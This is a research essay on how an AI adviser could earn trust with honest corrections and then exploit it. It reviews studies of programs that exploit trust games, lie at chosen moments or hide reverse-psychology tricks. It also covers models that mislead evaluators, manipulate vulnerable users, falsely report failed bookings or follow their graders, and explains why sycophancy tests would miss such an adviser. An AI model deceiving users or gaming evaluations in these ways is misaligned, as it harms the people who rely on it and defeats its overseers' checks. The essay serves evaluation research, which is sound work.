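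A repayment, like an adviser's correction, is worth making if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. Suppose an investor sends 5 units, which become 15. If the trustee returns 75%, it gives up 11.25 units. If the investor then sends 10 units instead of 5, the trustee receives 15 more, and it comes out ahead if it keeps more than three-quarters of the extra. The tenth round is the last, so no later investment can make up for a repayment. The program always had the current round number, but an adviser may not know when a user is about to leave.

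Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and had it play 155 people. This program too made large repayments in the early rounds when people invested little. Large early repayments were therefore weak evidence of which program a person was facing.

The fair program received its only reward after the tenth round, yet it learned to build trust from the beginning. So training can strengthen the early steps of a strategy even when the reward comes late, provided that the training scores the whole interaction. But it is much easier to score ten quick rounds as a whole than eight months of bookkeeping.

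The people in this experiment had little to lose. Each unit was worth one cent, so someone who never invested would have earned $2 from the game. The program also built trust by giving people money, much as a con man lets his victim win. It never told anyone they were wrong, and nobody had to judge its competence.

### Investors who are hard to win over

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with language models as the investors, training a new program to exploit each one. The program trained against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned an average of 377 units, compared with the original program's 273 against people. Google's Gemini 1.5 finished ahead of the program trained against it, with 224 units to 205. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, also finished ahead of theirs.

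GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing cautiously. They rarely invested more than half of their 20 units, even after the trustee had returned nearly everything, so the program had to keep returning units to keep them investing. But they also cut their investments over time when they faced a fair program, so both sides earned less than they could have. Similarly, a finance director who ignored her adviser's record would be safe from a bad investment tip but would miss out on an honest adviser's good ones.

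The same cautious models were easy to steer in another game, in which they chose between two planets 100 times in search of gold. A trained program decided when each planet would hold gold, but had to give both planets the same number of rewards. It raised GPT-4's preference for one planet from 57% to 93%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 62% to 95%. It did so partly by placing gold on the other planet when the model was unlikely to look there.

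In the earlier human version, Dezfouli and colleagues' program got people to choose its preferred option 70% of the time. Everything players saw was true, but the program made them miss most of the evidence against its choice. An adviser that decides which errors to mention has some of the same control over what a user learns about it.

### An assistant that knew when to lie

A program can also exploit people by giving them answers instead of money. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided points among the three students and the AI. The team earned the points given to whoever was right, then learned the correct answer.

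For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it could lie. It used a model of how the students' trust would change to decide when a lie would do the most damage. If it lied, it agreed with the student with the best record so far, provided that student was wrong. When all three students were right, it gave the right answer too, and when all three were wrong, it did not correct them.

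The AI therefore built credibility by being accurate and used that credibility to support other people's mistakes. The finance director's adviser could likewise endorse a bad investment that a respected colleague had proposed, instead of proposing one itself.

Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of trust. The simpler one came from psychology and predicts a person's average trust from how often the AI has been right (r) and wrong (w):

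trust = (1 + ar) / (2 + ar + bw),

where a and b are the weights she gives to successes and failures. Suppose that both weights are 1. After a single right answer, trust is 67%, and one lie lowers it to 50%. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust is 75%, and one lie lowers it only to 69%. A longer record makes each lie cheaper.

The other model was trained on data from earlier teams and used only the last five rounds. It predicted teams' scores better, and a longer history made little difference. If people judge an adviser mainly by its recent answers, it might gain their trust with a few good answers rather than eight months of corrections, and a few more might repair the damage after a lie.

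The 13 teams that faced the AI with the data-driven model scored significantly lower once it could lie (p < 0.01). Scores also fell among the 12 teams that faced the simpler version, but that could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two versions was significant, but a better understanding of trust may not fully explain it. The AIs also had somewhat different rewards and planned ahead differently, and the abstract of *Learning to Lie* for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 describes the psychological model as not far behind in predicting trust.

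The experiment is weaker evidence for earning trust first than it may seem. The researchers imposed the ten honest rounds, so the AI learned how to exploit trust but did not learn to earn it first. No team faced an AI that could lie from the start, so the results don't show how much the honest rounds added to the harm. Also, any assistant that went from mostly right to often wrong would lower the score of a team that kept giving it points.

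During the first ten rounds, the AI's correct answers will have contradicted some students and supported others, so this game is closer to strategic disagreement than the investment game is. But Musaffar and colleagues did not compare how much trust the AI gained by correcting students with how much it gained by rightly agreeing with them.

Students became suspicious and gave fewer and fewer points to the data-driven AI's answers during the attack, although Musaffar and colleagues think this came too late to prevent serious harm. The students learned the correct answer after every question, which the finance director could not do with her investment.

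The lies also became more frequent. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) reports that the AI lied in 260 of the 375 rounds in which it could, and more aggressively towards the end, when being distrusted would do it less harm. The researchers also asked language models to judge from records of the game whether the AI was helpful or malicious. Given ten rounds at a time, the best models were right about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given a single round, models without extra training always judged the AI to be helpful. The single-round instructions list the correct answer among the data, but nobody could have supplied that answer for the finance director's investment.

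### A robot that said the opposite

In these games, researchers built in the motive for betrayal by rewarding the programs for gains that came at people's expense. Deception can also emerge when a program is trying to help. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game in which a robot advises its partner on whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot knows whether the opponent has cheated, but the partner doesn't know that. When the simulated partner has little trust in the robot, she tends to do the opposite of what it recommends.

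The researchers rewarded the robot only for the team's success. It learned to use reverse psychology on a distrustful partner, telling her not to make an accusation to get her to make one. With its advice, she made the right decision 73% of the time when her trust was low, compared with 53% when the robot gave random advice. An adviser that had lost the finance director's trust might similarly warn her against an investment to get her to make it.

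Yu and colleagues then added the partner's trust to the robot's reward to discourage the trick. The robot used it less often but became much better at hiding it. If the opponent has not cheated and the partner makes no accusation, the cards stay face down and she never finds out that the robot misled her. When the reward depended only on winning, 12% of the robot's successful tricks stayed hidden this way. The share rose to 54% when trust always counted towards the reward, and to 88% when trust counted only while it was low.

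No real people took part, and the trick depends on the assumption that people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. It would not work on somebody who ignored the robot. But the effect of rewarding trust may apply more widely. A lie that nobody discovers does not reduce trust, so a reward for being trusted discourages only the lies that people are likely to discover. Developers who rewarded an adviser for keeping its users' trust might get one that was honest about invoices but lied about long-term investments.

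### Language models that break promises early

A language model can play such games without special training. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, each with five players and ten rounds. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards, all the players saw who had kept their word.

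When all five players were copies of the same model, the share of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Claude never broke a promise in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort, but it broke 61.9% in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice or all would lose. Llama broke 98.6% in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. A model's honesty in one game was therefore a poor predictor of how it would behave in another.

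A player building trust in order to exploit it would keep its promises at first and break them later. The table shows how often players broke their promises over time in six of the combinations.

| Game | Model | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | Claude | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| Splitting a restaurant bill | GPT-5.2 | 90–100% | 90–100% |
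| Paying into a shared fund | GPT-5.2 | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth |
| Matching the lowest effort | Llama | 72% | 10% by the end |
| Fishing from a shared lake | Claude | 95% | 41% by the end |
| Waiting for someone to volunteer | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth |

The rate rose over time only when GPT-5.2 was waiting for another player to volunteer. Even then, its private plans mentioned only 4.5% of the promises it went on to break, so it was probably reacting to the other players rather than carrying out a long plan. In the games with the most deception, the models had written more than 90% of their broken promises into their plans beforehand, but they planned to deceive in the current round rather than wait for a better opportunity. The language model in the Confidence Game also did not wait, and bluffed to collect its first fee.

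A broken promise in these games was not always harmful. In the game about sharing a restaurant bill, Llama usually said it would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left all five players better off. The private plans are text that the models wrote when asked, so they may not reveal what led to the models' choices.

Some players could exploit others without earning their trust first. When one Llama shared the bill with four Claudes, it averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claudes averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though Llama could see what the Claudes had ordered. Llama behaved as if it believed their promises to order cheaply, much as people tend to believe a new AI adviser.

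Players could gain trust by being honest even when their honesty didn't benefit the others. Claude and GPT-5.2 began by promising each other cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were still ordering the expensive meals but announcing them truthfully. Their payoffs had not improved, but their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. The ratings mostly measured whether a player would do as it said, and a user needs to know more than that about an adviser.

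The prospect of more rounds may encourage models to cooperate, as reputation theory predicts. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the expected length of a trust game between models. Most models had their highest earnings when they could expect about 13 rounds, and cooperation was also near its peak at that length. Making the game longer helped some models and hurt others, so it did not reliably increase cooperation.

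### When the user is another AI system

If a company asked a second AI system to check its AI adviser's recommendations, the adviser would have to win the trust of a machine as well as a person. A little friendly conversation may help. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model talk to each other. One copy then tried to change the other's answer to a disputed question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere.

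The researchers used the same arguments with and without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 were all easier to persuade after a conversation unrelated to the question. It made little difference whether the persuader had been told to be funny, empathetic or neither. Trust clearly carried over from one subject to another, but the persuader gained it through rapport, without correcting anything.

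Across the different ways of building trust, how much a model said it trusted its adviser was either weakly related to how easily it could be persuaded or moved in the opposite direction. Friendly conversation also made DeepSeek-V3 less willing to invest when the researchers raised the sum at stake to as much as $100,000. A checker could therefore accept an adviser's arguments more readily and still hesitate over a large payment.

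A good record can also make an AI checker less careful. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often six models checked a partner's work over a series of games. The four most capable models almost stopped checking a partner that had always been right. One of the smaller models, a version of Gemini Flash, still checked its teammates almost six times a game. If a partner made a mistake in the first game, the capable models checked it more often afterward, though their checking gradually declined again.

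The finance director would most need a capable AI checker when the adviser recommended the investment, but after eight months of accurate corrections, the checker might therefore have almost stopped examining the adviser's work by then. She could avoid this by requiring the same checks on every large payment, however good the adviser's record was.

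## What the training of language models rewards

The program in the investment game learned to build trust because its training counted the money from all ten rounds together. Developers have mostly scored chatbots one answer at a time, and people seldom enjoy hearing that they are wrong. Training should produce flattery and eliminate strategic disagreement if every contradiction lowers the score and nothing later makes up for it. But people's approval depends less on agreement than that, and some ordinary changes to training could reward disagreement.

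### How much approval favours agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 cases in which people had chosen the better of two AI answers, and estimated how 23 features of an answer, such as its truthfulness, affected their choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

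Sharma and colleagues also tested the program that scored answers when Anthropic trained Claude 2. They gave it users' misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and another that corrected the user. The program scored the agreeable answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually received the higher score, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so a typical agreeable answer would probably have scored lower.

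Training with that program would therefore discourage an adviser from telling the finance director that her total is wrong without showing why, but it could well encourage the adviser to show her the two ledger entries for the same invoice. The objection is weakest for clear, well-explained corrections, the kind a strategic adviser would want to make.

In a larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human judgments. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing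 models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries.

Some of that preference was justified, since users are often right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. How much training penalises a model for contradicting users therefore depends on whose preferences the developer collects.

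Developers also use language models as graders, and a grader's written instructions can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 admirable values. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model to show each value or its opposite. The copies wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when trained to show the values, compared with 36.9% when trained to show the opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

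### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

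The episode supports the objection, because adding users' immediate approval to the score probably helped make the model flatter users more. But it also suggests that other parts of the score had been discouraging flattery. A model trained on a mixture of approval, accuracy and safety can score well without agreeing with everyone.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

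OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a sensible remedy for flattery, which can please a user at first but lead her to a bad decision later. A correction that loses reward at first could also earn it back later, which would remove much of the objection to strategic disagreement.

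### How a later reward could reach an earlier correction

Suppose a chatbot advises each user for 20 sessions. In session 20, it recommends a product, and the developer adds 30 points to the chatbot's score if the user buys it. If the chatbot contradicts her in session 2, she rates that session 1 point lower but trusts the chatbot more afterwards, which raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 30%. The contradiction therefore adds an average of 3 points in session 20.

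If training scores each session separately, the contradiction loses 1 point and becomes rarer. If training adds up all 20 sessions, it gains 3 − 1 = 2 points and becomes more common. Developers often make later rewards count for less. If a reward loses 1% of its value for each session of delay, the 3 points are worth 2.5 in session 2. At 5% they are worth 1.2, which is still more than the 1 point the contradiction loses. At 10% they are worth only 0.45, so the contradiction leads to a net loss.

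The gain is also much harder to detect than the loss. Suppose that session ratings vary between users with a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting the 1-point loss fairly reliably (at two standard errors) would then take about 32 sessions with the contradiction and 32 without. Detecting the 2-point overall gain equally well would take about 490 complete histories of each kind, or about 300 times as many sessions, because the total depends so heavily on whether the user buys.

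Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Twenty sessions contain hundreds of remarks, and a simple training method strengthens every one of those remarks if the history ends in a sale. It takes an average over many histories to separate a useful correction from a greeting that happened to come before a sale.

A developer could shorten the delay with a second program that predicts the final outcome. After the contradiction in session 2, this program would raise its estimate of a sale from 20% to 30%, and training could credit the chatbot with 3 points immediately. The developer might build the program by searching old records for features of early conversations that tend to come before long subscriptions or large purchases. Training could then reward the contradiction while scoring only one session at a time.

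Scoring an adviser over a longer period doesn't necessarily make it dishonest. Honest corrections also bring benefits later, and a user whose tax return passes an audit may be grateful to the adviser who found the mistake in it. The danger depends on whether the scoring period also includes the harm. The table shows how this applies to the finance director, whose adviser makes its bad recommendation in the ninth month, a year before the loss appears.

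| Period that the score covers | Corrections in months 1 to 8 | Bad recommendation in month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Lose points if they annoy her | Gains points if it convinces her |
| One year | Gain points if they make her accept later advice | Gains points if it convinces her |
| Two years | Gain points if they make her accept later advice | Loses points when the investment fails |

A one-year score would be the worst of these, because it would reward both parts of the tactic: the corrections, which single-session scoring discourages, and the bad recommendation, which two-year scoring discourages. But no fixed period is long enough for every kind of harm, and some users never find out that bad advice caused a loss.

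### What memory has done so far

Memory would help an adviser build a reputation, but in current models personal information mostly increases agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user just before her question. With the description, the rate of wrongly agreeing with her rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

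Without the description, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of claims from users who seemed open to it. So they already tended to contradict the people who would mind least, as a strategic adviser would. Ordinary politeness could explain this equally well. The experiment also measured only single replies to invented users, so it could not show whether anyone's trust grew.

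### Models that learned which users to exploit

Training on users' approval can teach a model to behave badly with a few people while behaving well with the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave better ratings to sound advice, but some preferred encouragement. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

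A strategic adviser would be honest about invoices and dishonest about the reserve, varying by occasion rather than by person. Training could plausibly teach this in the same way, if accurate answers earned the most approval on easily checked questions and confident answers earned the most on the rest. The model could learn both behaviors without connecting them.

Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot book trips with a tool that failed. Simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

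This is the clearest case in these studies of training that made a model object to a user's plans because objecting raised its score. The objections would have looked like thoughtful advice to the user. But they helped the chatbot by avoiding a bad rating in the same conversation, and nobody measured whether they made users more willing to believe it later.

In another set of conversations, the reward came slightly later. The simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Because training credited these later ratings to the advice that came before them, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

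The researchers had less success with longer delays. When they scored up to ten steps together, training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with scoring one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method. Dezfouli and colleagues' fair program did learn from a single reward after ten rounds, though those rounds were much simpler.

### More convincing without being more correct

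The users in those experiments were programs the researchers had made exploitable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Each evaluator saw work from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

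The training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work as correct.

| Task | Basis of the training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | People's judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | People's general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
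| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model had learned to write programs that passed the tests people usually think of and failed harder ones. Its programs were also more difficult to read, so people relied even more on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues' score covered only the parts of a program that people would check, and the model learned to satisfy it, although nobody at the laboratory had asked for programs that were right only in those parts. When the researchers scored answers on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. The finance director's ledger is a test similar to the first score, and her adviser passes it every month.

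The study is relevant to the second half of the tactic, since these models did not contradict anyone to earn trust. It shows that ordinary training can make false advice more persuasive even when the developer wants accuracy. A developer that rewarded persuasion itself, for instance by scoring a financial advice model on sales, would strengthen this effect and have no reason to correct it.

### Deception across a whole conversation

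A model can also mislead by choosing what to mention, without making any statement that a judge would mark as false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. In one of its four tasks, a language model tried to persuade another, acting as a buyer, to visit a house with five features, such as its size. Another model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature at the beginning and end of the conversation. The deception score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when the conversation had moved the buyer's beliefs further from the truth.

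Tuning a model to follow instructions had opposite effects on deception in different tasks. When selling the house, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67 and the original 0.20. When giving nutrition advice, the tuned version scored 0.33 and the original 0.52. The researchers suggest that the tuned model was better at pursuing whatever goal it had, which made it more deceptive where deception helped. So a model's honesty about nutrition, like its honesty about invoices, would have been a poor guide to its honesty about a sale.

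Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller model to mislead the buyer as little as possible over the whole conversation. Its deception score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard tuned version, but it also scored lower on the selling task, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Scoring several turns together can therefore teach honesty as well as manipulation, if the score includes what the listener ends up believing.

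A strategic adviser would still score well on that measure. Suppose a buyer is equally unsure about all five features, so her total error is 5 × ½ = 2.5. The seller tells her the truth about four and convinces her of a lie about the fifth. Her total error falls to 1, so by this measure the conversation has left her better informed. Complete honesty would have reduced the error to 0, but the lie adds the same 1 point whether it concerns the colour of the paint or a collapsing roof. If the roof decides the sale and the developer also rewards sales, lying about the roof could easily earn the seller more reward than honesty would.

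### Rewarding the look of candour

After an embarrassment like the GPT-4o update, a developer might reward disagreement directly. If its graders give credit for disagreement without checking whether it is correct, training could produce a model that only appears candid. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested, but the arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A candid adviser is right 90% of the time, so it corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly disputes 8 of the 80 correct claims. A selective adviser objects only to the 12 mistakes it is sure about and can easily prove. A contrarian disputes 60 claims at random, and a flatterer disputes 5. The last three columns show each adviser's score under three grading rules.

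| Adviser | Right objections | Wrong objections | Mistakes missed | Count all objections | Subtract wrong from right | Also subtract missed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 18 | 8 | 2 | 26 | 10 | 8 |
| Selective | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Contrarian | 12 | 48 | 8 | 60 | −36 | −44 |
| Flatterer | 1 | 4 | 19 | 5 | −3 | −22 |

If training rewards a model for the number of objections it raises, the highest score goes to a model that objects whether or not anything is wrong. A developer would probably notice this, because users would complain. Checking whether the objections are correct fixes that problem, but a selective model, which reports only some of the mistakes it finds, then scores higher than a candid model, which reports them all. The selective model might only be cautious, but it would also score well if it stayed silent about mistakes that served its own aims.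 The candid model scores highest only if the grader also penalises silence, and to do that the grader has to know about every mistake, including those that nobody mentioned.

The closest experiment concerns AI auditors, models that question other models to find hidden faults. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor according to how concerning its findings were, and it learned to make up alarming ones. When they instead had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and made half of the training cases harmless, the auditor almost never raised a false alarm. The equivalent for sycophancy would be to include many users who are right, so that a model loses points for objecting to them.

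Training for candour may also work as intended. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for traits such as truthfulness. The model improved on subjects outside its training and on several general tests of alignment, and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models and attribute this partly to the quality of their training data.

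### Models that follow the grader

A model could be candid because it has learned that graders like candour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this motive in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

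Early in the run, the copy that believed graders rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed they rewarded honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's behavior had therefore come to depend much more on what it believed graders rewarded.

If an adviser like this were trained against sycophancy, it might contradict users because it expected a grader to approve. It could then stop being candid when it expected no grader, or one with different preferences. The adviser would be trying to satisfy its grader rather than gain influence over the user, so this would not be strategic disagreement. But it could cause similar harm if users had come to rely on its corrections.

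The result may not apply to all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference might come from the amount or variety of training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward on almost any task, whereas a habit of checking invoices earns it only in bookkeeping. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a way to measure such pressures, which would help researchers test arguments like this one.

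### Telling a habit from a plan

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions. In those terms, a habit of correcting people might be a computation that detects an error and points it out. A plan to gain trust by correcting people would also represent the user's later trust and what the model could do with it.

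Developers can sometimes predict whether training will strengthen a habit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes making such predictions from how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it earned. The developers used them to suppress faults such as unnecessary formatting. A similar calculation for corrections would show whether training strengthens the habit of making them, but not whether it does so because of their accuracy or their effect on later trust.

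To tell those two reasons apart, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same simulated users. They would score both copies on the accuracy of each answer, and the second copy also on whether users accepted a later recommendation. If the second copy corrected people more often without finding more of their real mistakes, training would have selected corrections for the influence they bring.

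Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether a model corrects people as part of a plan to gain their trust. They would teach one copy of the trained model that corrections increase people's trust in an adviser, and another copy that corrections reduce it. Both copies should correct people about equally often if the model is honest or acts from habit. A model that corrects people to gain trust should do so less often if it believes that corrections reduce trust. With about 300 trials for each copy, a difference between correction rates of 50% and 40% would be hard to explain by chance.

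The model's written reasoning would be weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions acted to suit graders in 39–42% of tests but reasoned openly about graders in 30–32%. Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy chatbot reason before it answered, and its reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. The finance director's adviser might likewise write that moving the reserve is in her best interests, whether it had a plan or was just in the habit of sounding sure.

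## Detecting the tactic in evaluations

An evaluator examining the finance director's adviser would probably begin with a sycophancy test. These tests mostly count how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong. An adviser that corrects people to gain their trust seldom gives in, so it would score about as well as an honest one. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to find out what a model's corrections depend on.

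### What sycophancy tests measure

Many tests ask a factual question and then dispute the answer. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes SycophancyEval, in which the user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The model's score gets worse each time it abandons the correct answer, which models often do. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

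These tests start from an answer the model has already given. Raising an error without being asked, as the finance director's adviser did with the double-counted invoice, is a different skill. The adviser could defend every answer it gave and still keep quiet about errors that suited it.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a broader test for replies that protect a user's self-image when criticism is called for. It uses requests for personal advice, including Reddit posts about quarrels. GPT-4o marks each reply yes or no for a given behaviour, and the tested model's score is the share of replies marked yes. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used the four behaviours in the table.

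| Behaviour | What counts as sycophantic | Would the invoice correction count? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's feelings or conduct | No |
| Indirectness | Softening criticism or guidance | No |
| Framing | Accepting the user's account of the situation | No |
| Moral sycophancy | Siding with whoever is asking | Not applicable |

Some of what ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy is ordinary kindness. People answering the same questions reassured the asker 22% of the time, compared with 76% for the models, and accepted the asker's framing 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the models. But no adjustment to these measures would catch the adviser, because it corrected the finance director directly and challenged what the director believed.

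In the last row, unlike the others, researchers describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side. The model fails if it tells both people that they were not at fault. Researchers don't need to know who was at fault, because an honest judge would not clear both. A test for strategic disagreement can similarly check whether the model's behaviour stays the same when certain things change, as an honest adviser's should.

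*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) measured sycophancy as users see it. About 1,000 people read AI replies, ranging from critical to wildly flattering, to someone in a conflict. They rated, for example, whether the AI would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. Trust and perceived competence were highest in the middle of the range. An adviser that was moderately supportive and corrected a few mistakes might therefore win people's trust without seeming sycophantic.

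Newer tests account for whether the user is right. SycoDrift, the set of 3,298 questions that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to study personalisation, labels each claim by how well founded it is. A grading model then sorts each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags replies that fail to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time. Disputing a valid claim doesn't trigger the flag, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score on that measure.

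SycoDrift's questions vary in subject, how much the claim matters, how open the user seems to disagreement and how she presses her case, but not in whether the model would benefit from her mistake. A model that let mistakes pass only when it benefited from them could therefore go through the whole set without being caught.

### What a single rate hides

A single number can be misleading even as a measure of giving way, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may be giving in or may have noticed that it was wrong. SycEval, a test of factual answers, therefore counts the two cases separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and one from wrong to right "progressive", and notes that a progressive change is not clearly an error.

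Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined the problem in about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 models. Each exchange contained a question, an answer and one line from the user, followed by a request to answer again. The researchers ran every exchange a second time without the user's line. Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so the effect of the line is the difference between how often they changed their answers with it and without it.

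When a user fairly confidently stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by about 17 points. Sonnet often redid the calculation when challenged, while most of Haiku's changes came in replies that showed no working.

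A model's measured sycophancy also depends on how the user objects. GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38 points more often when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an alternative. Across ten models, the rankings under these two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Klem and Peters note that rankings also differ because tests define sycophancy differently. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of eight models on ELEPHANT, which measures protection of the user's self-image, but the most sycophantic of three on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with the user's factual claims.

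Huang and Zhang compared their method with 14 earlier ones, nine of which fully scored changes against a known right answer. Those nine can show whether a model corrects itself selectively. Sonnet's selectivity is a virtue because it depends on which answer is right. A strategic adviser would also be selective, but would choose when to change its answer based on its own advantage. Huang and Zhang did not compare the methods on whether they consider the model's interests or its chances of influencing the user later.

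### How long the tests last

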